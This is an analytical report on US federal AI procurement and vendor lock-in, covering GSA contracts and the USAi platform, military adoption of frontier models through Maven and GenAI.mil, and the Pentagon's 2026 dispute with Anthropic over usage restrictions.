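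Microsoft then offered federal agencies a temporary free upgrade to the security products in its top government package, G5, and sent consultants to install them. Former Microsoft salespeople told ProPublica that the company knew agencies would find the products cumbersome and expensive to remove, and expected them to pay for the upgrade when the free period ended. Agencies did pay, and Microsoft displaced some of their existing security software vendors. Microsoft said its only aim was to answer an urgent request from the administration.

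ProPublica's account relies heavily on former employees, but the sequence it describes fits the theory well. Agencies got a free period, installation work raised the cost of leaving, and then the bill went up. Microsoft benefited again in 2025, because agencies that had moved up to G5 for the security offer also qualified for its free Copilot offer.

The precedent applies only partly to chatbots. Security software runs throughout an agency's computer systems, and Microsoft tied its own to the package that agencies already used for email and documents. ChatGPT and Claude began as separate products that an employee could quickly stop using. The precedent applies more closely to Copilot, and to any company's AI agents once an agency has connected them to its records.

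### The health department and Claude

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) cut off Claude in March 2026 and declared in October that no other product would meet its needs. The department had two suppliers throughout. According to FedScoop's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide*, HHS made Claude available to staff in December 2025, a couple of months after ChatGPT.

In March, after President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, HHS disabled staff access to Claude. The technology office of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of HHS, told people by email to move their work to "one of the department's other approved enterprise AI solutions", according to Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool*. The FDA also began moving its chatbot, Elsa, from Claude to Gemini.

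NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude* quotes an FDA employee as saying the decision to stop using Claude would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts". Claude had been available across the department for only about three months, so the employee was probably thinking of tools and methods that FDA staff had developed earlier. HHS could replace the chat service in a day because staff had another chatbot to use. Rebuilding the specialised work would have taken longer, though nobody has published a measure of how much work the department lost.

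By October Claude was back in use at HHS. On 19 October the department announced that it intended to give Anthropic a sole-source (non-competitive) contract to keep the service running until it could hold a competition. *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (Alder, 2026) reports that HHS listed its needs as chat, drafting, summarisation, data-analysis workflows, access for applications and administrative controls. HHS argued that only Claude could meet them, because Claude was Anthropic's own technology and the requirement was "continuity of the existing Claude deployment".

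The argument is close to circular, because only Claude can satisfy a requirement to keep using Claude. Tillipman told Alder that the notice appeared to be an admission of dependence, and that the services HHS described were fairly general chatbot functions. Tillipman added that if switching was too painful or expensive, the department had negotiated badly despite many warnings.

The notice may overstate how hard the supplier would be to replace. An agency that wants to skip competition has to explain why one supplier is uniquely suitable, which gives its officials an incentive to exaggerate. Anthropic's $1 offer was due to expire on 31 October, and a short contract with the existing supplier may have been the easiest way to avoid a gap in service. Another reason for caution is that HHS had just spent part of the year without Claude.

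Even so, the case counts somewhat against the view that having a second supplier keeps switching easy. HHS had ChatGPT and experience working without Claude, yet it preferred a noncompetitive purchase to switching. If leaving had been easy, the department would probably have let the subscription lapse or waited for the competition. The notice is therefore some evidence that dependence affected a government decision, although it concerned a temporary purchase, not AI regulation.

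The notice could have weakened the department's bargaining position because HHS had publicly told Anthropic that it saw no alternative. GSA limited the damage eight days later by announcing the 40% discount for all agencies. HHS says it will eventually choose several companies for a blanket purchase agreement, which would let its offices order from any of them. This would lower transaction costs because the department would already have contracts with the alternatives.

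### Portability and pricing terms

Portability terms give a customer the right to move its data and work to another provider. Under the White House's 2025 purchasing memorandum, M-25-22, agencies should look for such terms when they buy AI. By Tillipman's standard, an agency should be able to recreate its essential data, relationships and workflows with a different provider, which requires much more than a file of old conversations.

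Portability terms reduce transaction costs much more than learning costs. If the contract requires a common format, an agency can export documents, saved instructions and chat records without much difficulty. But instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another, so someone still has to test and rewrite them. If an AI agent has access to ten databases, the agency must connect and approve its replacement for each one. A contract also can't transfer the habits that several thousand employees have formed with the old system.

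An agency also has to negotiate exit terms before it adopts a product, while the seller wants the sale and may agree to help with a future exit. Afterwards the seller has less reason to agree, because the agency already needs the product. Threatening to walk away over the exit terms puts little pressure on a company that is giving the agency a year of free service.

Most-favoured pricing requires a seller to give the government a price at least as good as some other customer gets. It addresses the price the government pays rather than the cost of switching to another seller. GSA has long used a version called the price reductions clause. Under this clause, the seller and GSA agree on a commercial customer or group of customers for comparison, and if the seller cuts its price to them, it must cut the government's price too. GSA exempts sellers that instead report data on each government sale.

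The theory of switching costs gives this idea some support. A seller that must charge everyone the same price can't raise it for locked-in customers without deterring new ones. OpenAI's and Anthropic's percentage discounts work similarly because they tie the government's price to the list price. Federal agencies provide only a small share of these companies' revenue, so a company would be unlikely to raise list prices for all its business customers just to collect more from the government.

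However, this protection depends on which customers the agency is compared with. Large companies negotiate deals with different volumes, support and models, so a seller can argue that none is comparable to an agency. Commercial customers may also be locked in, which would make their prices a poor guide to the competitive price. Price guarantees can even discourage discounts to other customers, because the seller must extend every price cut to the government. A most-favoured price also wouldn't reduce the work an agency would have to do to leave the supplier.

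### USAi

GSA tries to reduce lock-in through USAi, a platform that lets agencies use models from several companies in one place. GSA launched it in August 2025 as a free way to experiment. It has a chat interface, a management console for tracking use, and an application programming interface (API) that lets an agency's own software send requests to a model. In April 2026 its suppliers included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Anthropic, and 15 agencies were using it while others waited for access, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* (2026).

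The platform lowers switching costs because employees keep the same interface when the model behind it changes, and programmers can send requests to another model without arranging another purchase. GSA also handles much of the security work, which Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, described as "the boring work" that otherwise takes each agency months (Bracken, 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*).

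Agencies also need to know whether a substitute is good enough. GSA is working on this with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They plan to test models on real federal tasks and publish guidelines and checklists for other agencies. An agency with good results for three models on its own work would risk less by switching suppliers.

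Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, acknowledged to FedScoop that USAi's users lack full control over the service and complete freedom to choose models, and that it suits general purposes better than specialised ones. Specialised tools are often the hardest to move. Whitman later said that USAi offered a baseline level of access and was not meant to be an "end-all, be-all" (MeriTalk, *GSA Weighs Cost Model for USAi Platform in 2027*, 2026).

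Agencies have had to pay for USAi since September 2026, as Will (2026) reported in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*. They pay a platform fee plus the cost of their usage. GSA had planned the change in its budget so that the platform could cover its costs. Palmer said that GSA still aimed to pass on the OneGov savings.

The fee for using USAi works against the platform's purpose of letting agencies change models, because an agency that buys directly from OpenAI under the new agreement doesn't pay it. Many agencies will think the fee worth paying to avoid a security approval process that takes months. But an office that is short of money and happy with one supplier has a reason to buy direct and put off the question of how to leave, and lock-in develops from decisions like this.

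A shared platform also concentrates control. When the administration turned against Anthropic in early 2026, GSA removed the company from both USAi and its purchasing schedule, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). Agencies with other models on the platform had an immediate replacement, but they lost access to Claude through a decision they hadn't made, regardless of whether it suited their work.

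The Center for Procurement Advocacy prefers commercial platforms. In its paper, the group recommended that agencies buy from a set of companies that each offer many models, and argued that portable data and software would reduce lock-in. Its members include Amazon, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, which sell such platforms. An agency that followed the advice could change models more easily but might find it hard to leave the platform.

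### GSA's AI contract clause

GSA has also tried to write protections into contracts from the start. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), it circulated a first draft of an AI clause in January 2026 and a second in March, then issued an official notice and request for comments on 17 June. It held a public listening session in July and took comments on the June version until 3 August.

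The March draft of the GSA's AI clause would have required suppliers to use open, standard data formats and APIs, and barred them from using proprietary formats that required an extra licence. Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA’s Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, supported those terms but objected to a broader ban on proprietary technologies that create dependence on a vendor, because it would have dictated how companies build their products as well as how customers leave.

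Much of the draft covered matters unrelated to switching suppliers. It required AI made in America, gave the government ownership of feedback and set rules against ideological bias. It also barred systems from refusing lawful government requests because of the supplier's own policies, in line with the Pentagon's "any lawful use" standard. Its terms would have overridden a seller's commercial contracts, even though procurement rules generally direct agencies to buy commercial products on the market's usual terms.

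The company that held the government contract would also have been responsible for the compliance of every AI provider behind its product. In Tillipman's example, a small firm sells a document-analysis tool built on Claude. The firm would be responsible for Anthropic's compliance, with little power to check or enforce it, and could face triple damages under the False Claims Act. Large companies could absorb that risk or negotiate around it more easily than small ones. A clause meant to reduce dependence might therefore have left the government with fewer suppliers.

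The June revision narrowed the draft rule considerably, to contracts in which a large language model processes government data, but it made the duties within that scope more detailed and enforceable, according to the law firm PilieroMazza (2026). Robles (2026) reported in mid-July, in *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms*, that contractors considered the revision an improvement but wanted more changes.

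More than 75 comments arrived by the August deadline. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that GSA had no authority to make one for the whole government and that a platform company could not take responsibility for models it didn't control. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' group, similarly said its members could not guarantee that another company's model was neutral or stop that company's staff from reviewing content. Some companies warned that they might seek government business outside GSA's contracts. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) summarises the objections.

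Nvidia's objection bears most directly on lock-in. The company said the rule would shut out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The publisher of such a model may have no relationship with the government and never see its data, so it could not take on the duties that the contractor was supposed to pass along. Nvidia cited a letter in which more than 230 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, argued that open models help users avoid being tied to one provider. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the argument is sound. A supplier can't withdraw a model that an agency has already downloaded, and the agency can move it to another cloud.

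GSA issued the clause around the end of September as a deviation, a temporary departure from the existing regulation that officials can apply before formal rulemaking is complete. Agencies could use it immediately in new contracts, and it became mandatory on 19 October. It was still in force as a deviation in late November, with the permanent rule to follow, according to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026).

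*GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reported that GSA had made some of the changes industry wanted. It cut the list of "unbiased AI principles" and clarified which records of government use count as protected data. The final wording on protected data closely resembles a test that Tillipman had proposed. Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation had also criticised the bias rules, so the changes are weak evidence that being suppliers gave AI companies influence over the rules. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still thought that parts of the clause could keep technology companies out of the government market, according to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026).

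One set of terms in the issued clause could make it easier for agencies to leave a supplier. Suppliers must give notice when they change a model, and the government gets access to the successor and can run its own tests on it, as Zava described. AI companies replace their models often, and each time an agency must check whether its tools still work. Once it has prepared those tests, running them on a rival's model takes relatively little extra work. A supplier's upgrade is therefore a good time to compare alternatives, if the agency has the staff to do so.

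The clause may not cover every purchase. GSA added the $1 prices for ChatGPT and Claude by amending a reseller's existing contract, and a requirement for new contracts doesn't automatically apply to such amendments. GSA can fix this by adding the clause to existing contracts or, as with OpenAI's renewal, by including its AI terms in the deal itself. Tillipman expected most agencies to accept GSA's standard terms instead of negotiating their own, so their protection will depend largely on what GSA puts in the permanent rule.

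## How frontier models reached military and intelligence networks

In 2025, a civilian agency could get a chatbot by placing a one-dollar order. Military and intelligence agencies faced two further obstacles. The leading AI companies prohibited much military work, and classified networks are not connected to the internet, where the companies normally run their models. The companies dropped most of their prohibitions between January 2024 and February 2025. The network obstacle took longer to overcome and gave Anthropic a lead of more than a year.

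### The companies relax their rules

In 2018 Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google did not renew the contract, and it published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons, according to the privacy group EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). Palantir soon replaced Google on the programme. At the start of 2024 Google's pledge was still in force, and OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had restrictions of their own.

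OpenAI was the first to loosen its restrictions on military use. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policies banned both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that the company then rewrote the page, removing "military and warfare" but still telling customers not to "develop or use weapons". The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) describes the rewrite only as making the rules clearer and more specific to each service.

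A spokesperson, Niko Felix, told The Intercept that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and hoped the update would give it "the ability to have these discussions". Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, objected that the new wording seemed to put legality ahead of safety.

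Anthropic made a narrower change in mid-2024. It kept its general rules but wrote exceptions into its contracts with selected agencies, which could then use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis". Anthropic's examples included combating human trafficking and warning early of military activity. The bans on designing or using weapons, on disinformation and on malicious cyber operations stayed in force.

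In November 2024 Meta opened its Llama models to US defence and intelligence agencies and to 14 partner companies, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. This was an exception to Meta's usual terms, which forbid military use, according to PhoneArena's *Meta is letting the US military access its AI models*. Anyone can download Llama, so the exception mainly gave US agencies legal permission to use it. Clegg (2024) argued in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that American open models should become the world standard before Chinese ones did. Chinese researchers had already adapted an older Llama model for military purposes, a use Meta called unauthorised.

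The following month, OpenAI and the weapons maker Anduril announced a partnership to help US forces "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats", mainly drones. They planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats and operations, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024). The companies presented the work as protecting personnel from attack. It would violate a ban on weapons if a system that helps shoot down drones counts as a weapon.

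On 4 February 2025, Google dropped the pledge in its AI principles not to pursue weapons or anything else built mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Neowin's *Google no longer promises to refrain from using AI in military weaponry* reproduces the old passage. When Love, Solon and Alba (2025) asked for comment for *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, the company sent a blog post arguing that democracies should lead in AI development.

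OpenAI has since moved towards case-by-case approval. Its general policy still forbids developing or using weapons, and since 20 November 2026 it has required customers to get approval for any national security purpose. Approved partners can get exceptions. OpenAI's principles for those partnerships do not rule out offensive operations or work on targeting, as long as humans exercise "appropriate" judgment over the use of force.

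The changes between January 2024 and February 2025 all came before the Pentagon's first large agreements with these companies, in the summer of 2025. The military did not yet depend on their models in January 2024, so dependence can't explain the changes. The companies were adapting to a customer they hoped to win, and any influence probably ran from the military to the companies. The prospect of contracts may not have been the main reason, though. Meta and Google both gave geopolitical reasons, and each company could see its rivals making changes too.

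### From contract to classified network

The first step, getting a contract, has become the quickest. In September 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that other transaction agreements and online marketplaces had cut the time to choose a supplier "from months to single-digit days", according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). On the department's Tradewinds marketplace, a company can satisfy the competition requirement with a five-minute video. A developer can also enter as part of another company's product, as Anthropic did through Palantir in November 2024.

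The model must also run on computers approved for classified information, because officials on a classified network can't send questions to a company's ordinary servers. Anthropic and Palantir put Claude in an environment accredited for Impact Level 6, which Palantir already operated on Amazon's cloud. They said only "a limited number of companies" held that accreditation. A developer without such a partner would have to build its own environment and get it accredited.

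The system then needs authority to operate, usually after testing. Stanley called these approvals one of the "clear bottlenecks" and said the process from a call for proposals to authority to operate could take 18 months. His office is trying out AI tools to shorten the process.

ChatGPT took nearly seven months from its announcement to reach even GenAI.mil, an unclassified Pentagon platform, although OpenAI had held a Pentagon agreement since the previous summer. OpenAI announced the plan on 9 February 2026 in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). In June it expected a debut in early July, according to *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026). Users got access on 31 August, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) described as months of security testing.

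The developer also needs people with security clearances, because nobody else can work on a model inside a classified network. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), on its February deal for classified work, promises cleared engineers to help officials and cleared safety researchers to help improve the systems. The models run only in the cloud, not on drones or other equipment in the field, and OpenAI operates its own safety software around them. OpenAI also says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. Four months after the deal, President Trump's NSPM-11 told agencies to make sure no supplier could disable a system personnel rely on. That requirement may be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's degree of control.

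Finally, someone has to connect the model to the software that officials use. Palantir's AI Platform does this in the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI tool for intelligence and targeting. Palantir's commercial customers can pick a model from a catalogue. The choice is much smaller on classified networks, as explained in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

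### How long a first entrant stays ahead

A first entrant's lead comes mainly from finding a host and getting accredited, because a rival can now sign a contract within days. While competitors still had to complete those steps, Anthropic was learning what classified users needed. In June 2025 it introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for them. Anthropic said that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and were better at languages and dialects important to national security, and that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using them.

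CSIS describes Anthropic as the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified networks, though Microsoft had announced an isolated version of OpenAI's GPT-4 for intelligence agencies six months earlier. Claude was still the only model available in the military's classified systems in February 2026, 15 months after it arrived through Palantir, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later said, "it wasn't like I could just turn on a few other models that easily".

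Those 15 months overstate how long a determined rival would have needed. OpenAI says it initially held back from classified work because it did not think its safeguards were ready. The companies that follow should also have an easier path, because Palantir, not Anthropic, controls the accredited environment and the connection to Maven, and it can reuse both for another company's model. In DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that Anthropic had "paved the way" for the others.

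### What language models add to Maven

Maven puts intelligence from many sources on one map. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. Computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite or drone footage. A user can check a target, compare the aircraft or weapons that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result without leaving the system.

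Language models answer questions in plain English, analyse documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. They also help officials find the rules about what intelligence they may share with allies.

The US military used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. But Claude reached classified networks only in November 2024, so the exercise results mostly or entirely reflect Maven's other parts. The available estimate for language models comes from an anonymous official, who told the journalist Katrina Manson that they made targeting five times faster, on top of the gain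 from computer vision. If that is right, Maven could run without a language model but would be much slower.

Replacing Palantir would be harder than replacing any one model. The military would keep its maps, data connections and trained users if it changed models, but it might have to rebuild those systems and retrain its users if it changed integrators. Maven has taken over the work of "six, eight, ten" earlier systems, Stanley told Defense One, and every US combatant command uses it. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS inferred about 80,000 a year later from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Bloomberg (2026) reported that a Pentagon memo of 9 March 2026 put the Army in charge of Maven's contracts and set out to make Maven a programme of record, with its own place in the defence budget, before the end of September.

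Palantir says its software works with any model. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, said in March 2026 that the company's products were integrated with Anthropic's and would "probably be integrated with other LLMs". Supporting several models evidently still requires connecting and testing each one.

### The $200 million agreements

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to develop prototypes of "frontier AI projects". OpenAI's agreement came first, in June, the same month the Army commissioned an OpenAI executive as a reserve officer.

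The $200 million was a ceiling, the most the government could spend without a new or amended agreement. The government is legally committed to spend only what officials obligate, and it pays the company only for work, so a company may receive a small fraction of the ceiling. According to its contract notice, the Pentagon obligated just under $2 million to OpenAI at signing, about 1% of the ceiling, though later orders could have added much more.

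Even the full $200 million ceiling would be small next to most of these companies' sales. Google's parent, Alphabet, reported more than $400 billion in revenue for 2025, so the ceiling would be less than 0.05% of that. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put its annualised revenue at over $20 billion at the end of 2025, so the ceiling would be less than 1%. Anthropic announced annualised revenue of $14 billion in February 2026, which puts the ceiling at about 1.4%. The ceiling mattered more to xAI, which had much lower sales in 2025. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which has the government as a major customer.

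These agreements therefore gave the Pentagon little financial power over Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. It has more over Palantir, whose contract ceiling for Maven passed $1 billion in May 2025. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 included $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management system, the Joint Fires Network. A model the Pentagon spends little on can still be hard to replace, because the work lost without it could be worth far more than the contract.

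### GenAI.mil

Most military users of frontier AI use it through GenAI.mil, which the Defense Department launched for unclassified work on 9 December 2025, with Gemini as its first model. In a message that Joint Base San Antonio quoted, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that AI "should be your teammate" and told the workforce to start using the platform immediately and to work with AI every day.

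ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the Pentagon's enterprise generative AI portal on 31 August 2026, and both were approved for sensitive unclassified data at Impact Level 5. ChatGPT Mil offers chat, file handling and custom assistants for repeated tasks such as filling out travel forms. Grok comes from Starshield AI, which shares its name with SpaceX's government business. The Pentagon had also planned to add Claude, but a dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses ended that plan, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

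The Department of War published two of the user counts below, one in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* and the other in a June notice (Department of War, 2026). Michael gave the December and mid-June figures in a speech covered by DefenseScoop (2026). The last two appeared in Fortune (2026) and Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026).

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
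|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80,000 | AI users in the department |
| February 2026 | Over 1 million | Unique users since the launch |
| 12 June 2026 | 1.5 million | Personnel using the platform |
| Late June 2026 | Over 1.6 million | Personnel who had used it in its first six months |
| 31 August 2026 | 1.7 million | Users, out of a workforce of about 3 million |
| 24 September 2026 | Over 2 million | Users in one week |

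Most of these figures appear to count everyone who had ever used the platform, even once. The September figure is more informative because it covers a single week, but it is hard to reconcile with the others because it exceeds the total number of users less than four weeks earlier. The arrival of ChatGPT and Grok may have attracted several hundred thousand new users, or the department may have changed how it counts contractors or people who use more than one model. In its February announcement, OpenAI described the platform as "used by 3 million" personnel, but that was the number with access. The department was then counting only a little over a million users.

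With three models available, GenAI.mil's users could quickly replace any one of them for ordinary chat, but their agents may be harder to move. Personnel had created 100,000 agents by late April, according to DefenseScoop (2026), and the department counted hundreds of thousands by May. Gemini was the only model on the platform until the end of August, so these early agents presumably ran on it. If Google left, staff would have to rebuild or at least retest the useful ones, though many may be simple experiments that wouldn't need replacing.

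The department has also begun to move other services onto GenAI.mil. In June it transferred GAMECHANGER, its search tool for policy documents. This makes the platform harder to give up, but the department runs it and can change the models behind it.

### Eight companies for the classified networks

The agreements of 1 May 2026 extended the department's choice of suppliers to Impact Levels 6 and 7. The eight companies agreed to provide resources for deploying their technology "for lawful operational use". The Pentagon did not answer DefenseScoop's questions about which of the companies already had security authorisation.

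The agreements were also a smaller expansion than seven new deals would have been. OpenAI confirmed that its agreement was the one it had announced about two months earlier, according to AP's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*. Oracle became the eighth company later on the day the agreements were announced. Amazon and Microsoft had worked on classified systems for years, and it was unclear whether the agreements changed much for them. Nvidia and Reflection were new to classified work. Both make open models, which are harder for a supplier to withdraw.

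A person familiar with one company's agreement told AP that it called for human oversight of missions in which AI acts with some autonomy. OpenAI had published similar terms in February. After public criticism, it added a clause on 2 March against deliberate surveillance of people in the United States, and it said intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

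The Pentagon planned a working group with AI companies, cloud providers and its own policy staff, and OpenAI said it would take part. Membership would give a supplier regular access to officials who write the rules, and so an opportunity for influence, but it is not evidence that any decision changed.

Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, said the department also wanted to bring GenAI.mil to classified networks, with more models. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* quotes him as expecting additional models "within the next few months". The next two arrived on the unclassified platform four months later. Palantir must also connect a model before Maven's users can use it, and after the May announcement CSIS could not say which of the new suppliers' models, if any, would become available in Maven.

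### The department's case for adoption

The department's main argument is speed. It says that staff using GenAI.mil have cut many tasks "from months to days". Stanley said that commanders who used to wait hours for satellite images now get them within minutes, with possible targets already marked. Officials also argue that the United States shouldn't hold back while its rivals advance. Asked about calls to slow AI development, the Pentagon's top AI officer said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to Graham.

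A related argument is that the military collects more information than people can examine. A satellite company's technology chief told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Stanley therefore called keeping the old methods "the most risky course of action".

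Kahn made a more modest case. She called the Pentagon "a world of paper", where AI could help with rigid forms and talking points. She thought comparing several models would teach users where each one fails. She also wanted training against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

Volume is a convincing reason to use software for sorting images, where an analyst can check what it has marked. The general claims about time saved are weaker, because the department has not said which tasks it measured or how often staff had to correct the results. Faster targeting can also expose problems in planning. Maven helped US forces strike thousands of targets in the Iran war, and Stanley said the war had shown that the department needed a better way to plan operations around the munitions it would have over the next 90 days.

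## The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

In February 2026, the Defense Department decided to remove Claude, then the only frontier model on the military's classified networks, in a dispute over Anthropic's terms. The dispute is the best available test of who depended on whom, because a side that could not do without the other would have had to give in on those terms, and neither did.

### Two limits and an ultimatum

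For about two years, the military used Claude under conditions Anthropic set. By January 2026, these allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon did not treat the conditions as a security problem at the time, and gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

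In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy in a memorandum on AI strategy, which required an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services. Such a clause removes the supplier's own limits and leaves only those set by law, which government lawyers interpret first.

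Anthropic had different reasons for its two refusals. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a legal use could still be an abuse. The company also argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. Better models might remove the objection to autonomous weapons, but not the one to surveillance.

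Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December to March. The two sides also argued in public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and weapons in democracies, while Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling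 companies to supply what national security requires.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access requested. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

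Michael finished a four-page risk memorandum afterwards, on 2 March, and Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days.

### How hard Claude was to replace

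Michael has said he discovered that the military relied on a single AI supplier with no substitute ready. The administration's deadlines fit that account, because it told most civilian agencies to stop using Claude immediately but gave the Pentagon six months. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act is stronger evidence, since a buyer with good alternatives has little reason to compel a sale. His remark about having many other vendors was a bargaining position, and in February none of those vendors had a model running on the military's classified networks.

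The 180 days ended on 1 September. By June the department was reportedly about two-thirds of the way through the transition. At a steady pace, it would have finished between mid-July and late August, before the deadline. But the pace may have slowed, because the easiest systems to switch usually go first.

The schedule for replacing Claude was tight. The department had allowed itself less time to replace it everywhere than it took to add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, and it did not announce its wider group of suppliers for classified work until May.

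The military kept using Claude, as the phase-out allowed, and news reports described its use in operations after the President's order. In May, a judge hearing Anthropic's case still referred to the model "they're currently using", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). It is unclear whether the department had removed every copy by 1 September.

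The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, appears to have started using a new Anthropic model after the removal order, which covered all of the department's systems. In April, Anthropic announced that it would deploy the model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. The NSA began to deploy it around the same time, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The agency may have had an exemption, or have relied on a March court order that suspended part of the government's action. If the reports are right, they suggest that the NSA saw no equally good substitute for Mythos, even though the department had named Anthropic a security risk.

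The break disrupted work at contractors and at least one federal agency. Trade associations told the court that their members had seen contracts terminated, partnerships frozen and "workflows thrown into disarray", and that some had to re-engineer products they sold to the government. One Anthropic partner, which had been paying the company millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used Claude. The total loss in dollars or hours cannot be calculated from these accounts.

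The evidence points to real but limited dependence. Replacing Claude required many months of work, and the department chose to do it rather than accept two restrictions. But staff could keep using Claude while they prepared its replacement, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move. A supplier's sudden failure would have disrupted the department's work much more.

Anthropic could not have caused such a failure by switching Claude off. It gave the court unrebutted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model already running on the department's systems. Each new version had to pass testing by the department and its cloud providers before it replaced the old one. The department therefore depended on Anthropic mainly for future models. Judge Gregory Katsas made a similar point at the May hearing when he said that AI three months later would be "totally different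 from the AI of today".

### What Anthropic stood to lose

Anthropic could afford to lose its Pentagon agreement, which was worth up to $200 million and was small next to its revenue, but it stood to lose much more business from other customers. It estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it.

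The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, gave this little weight because she had already suspended the measures by then. The growth still suggests that the lasting commercial damage was small, though it might have been greater without the court's protection.

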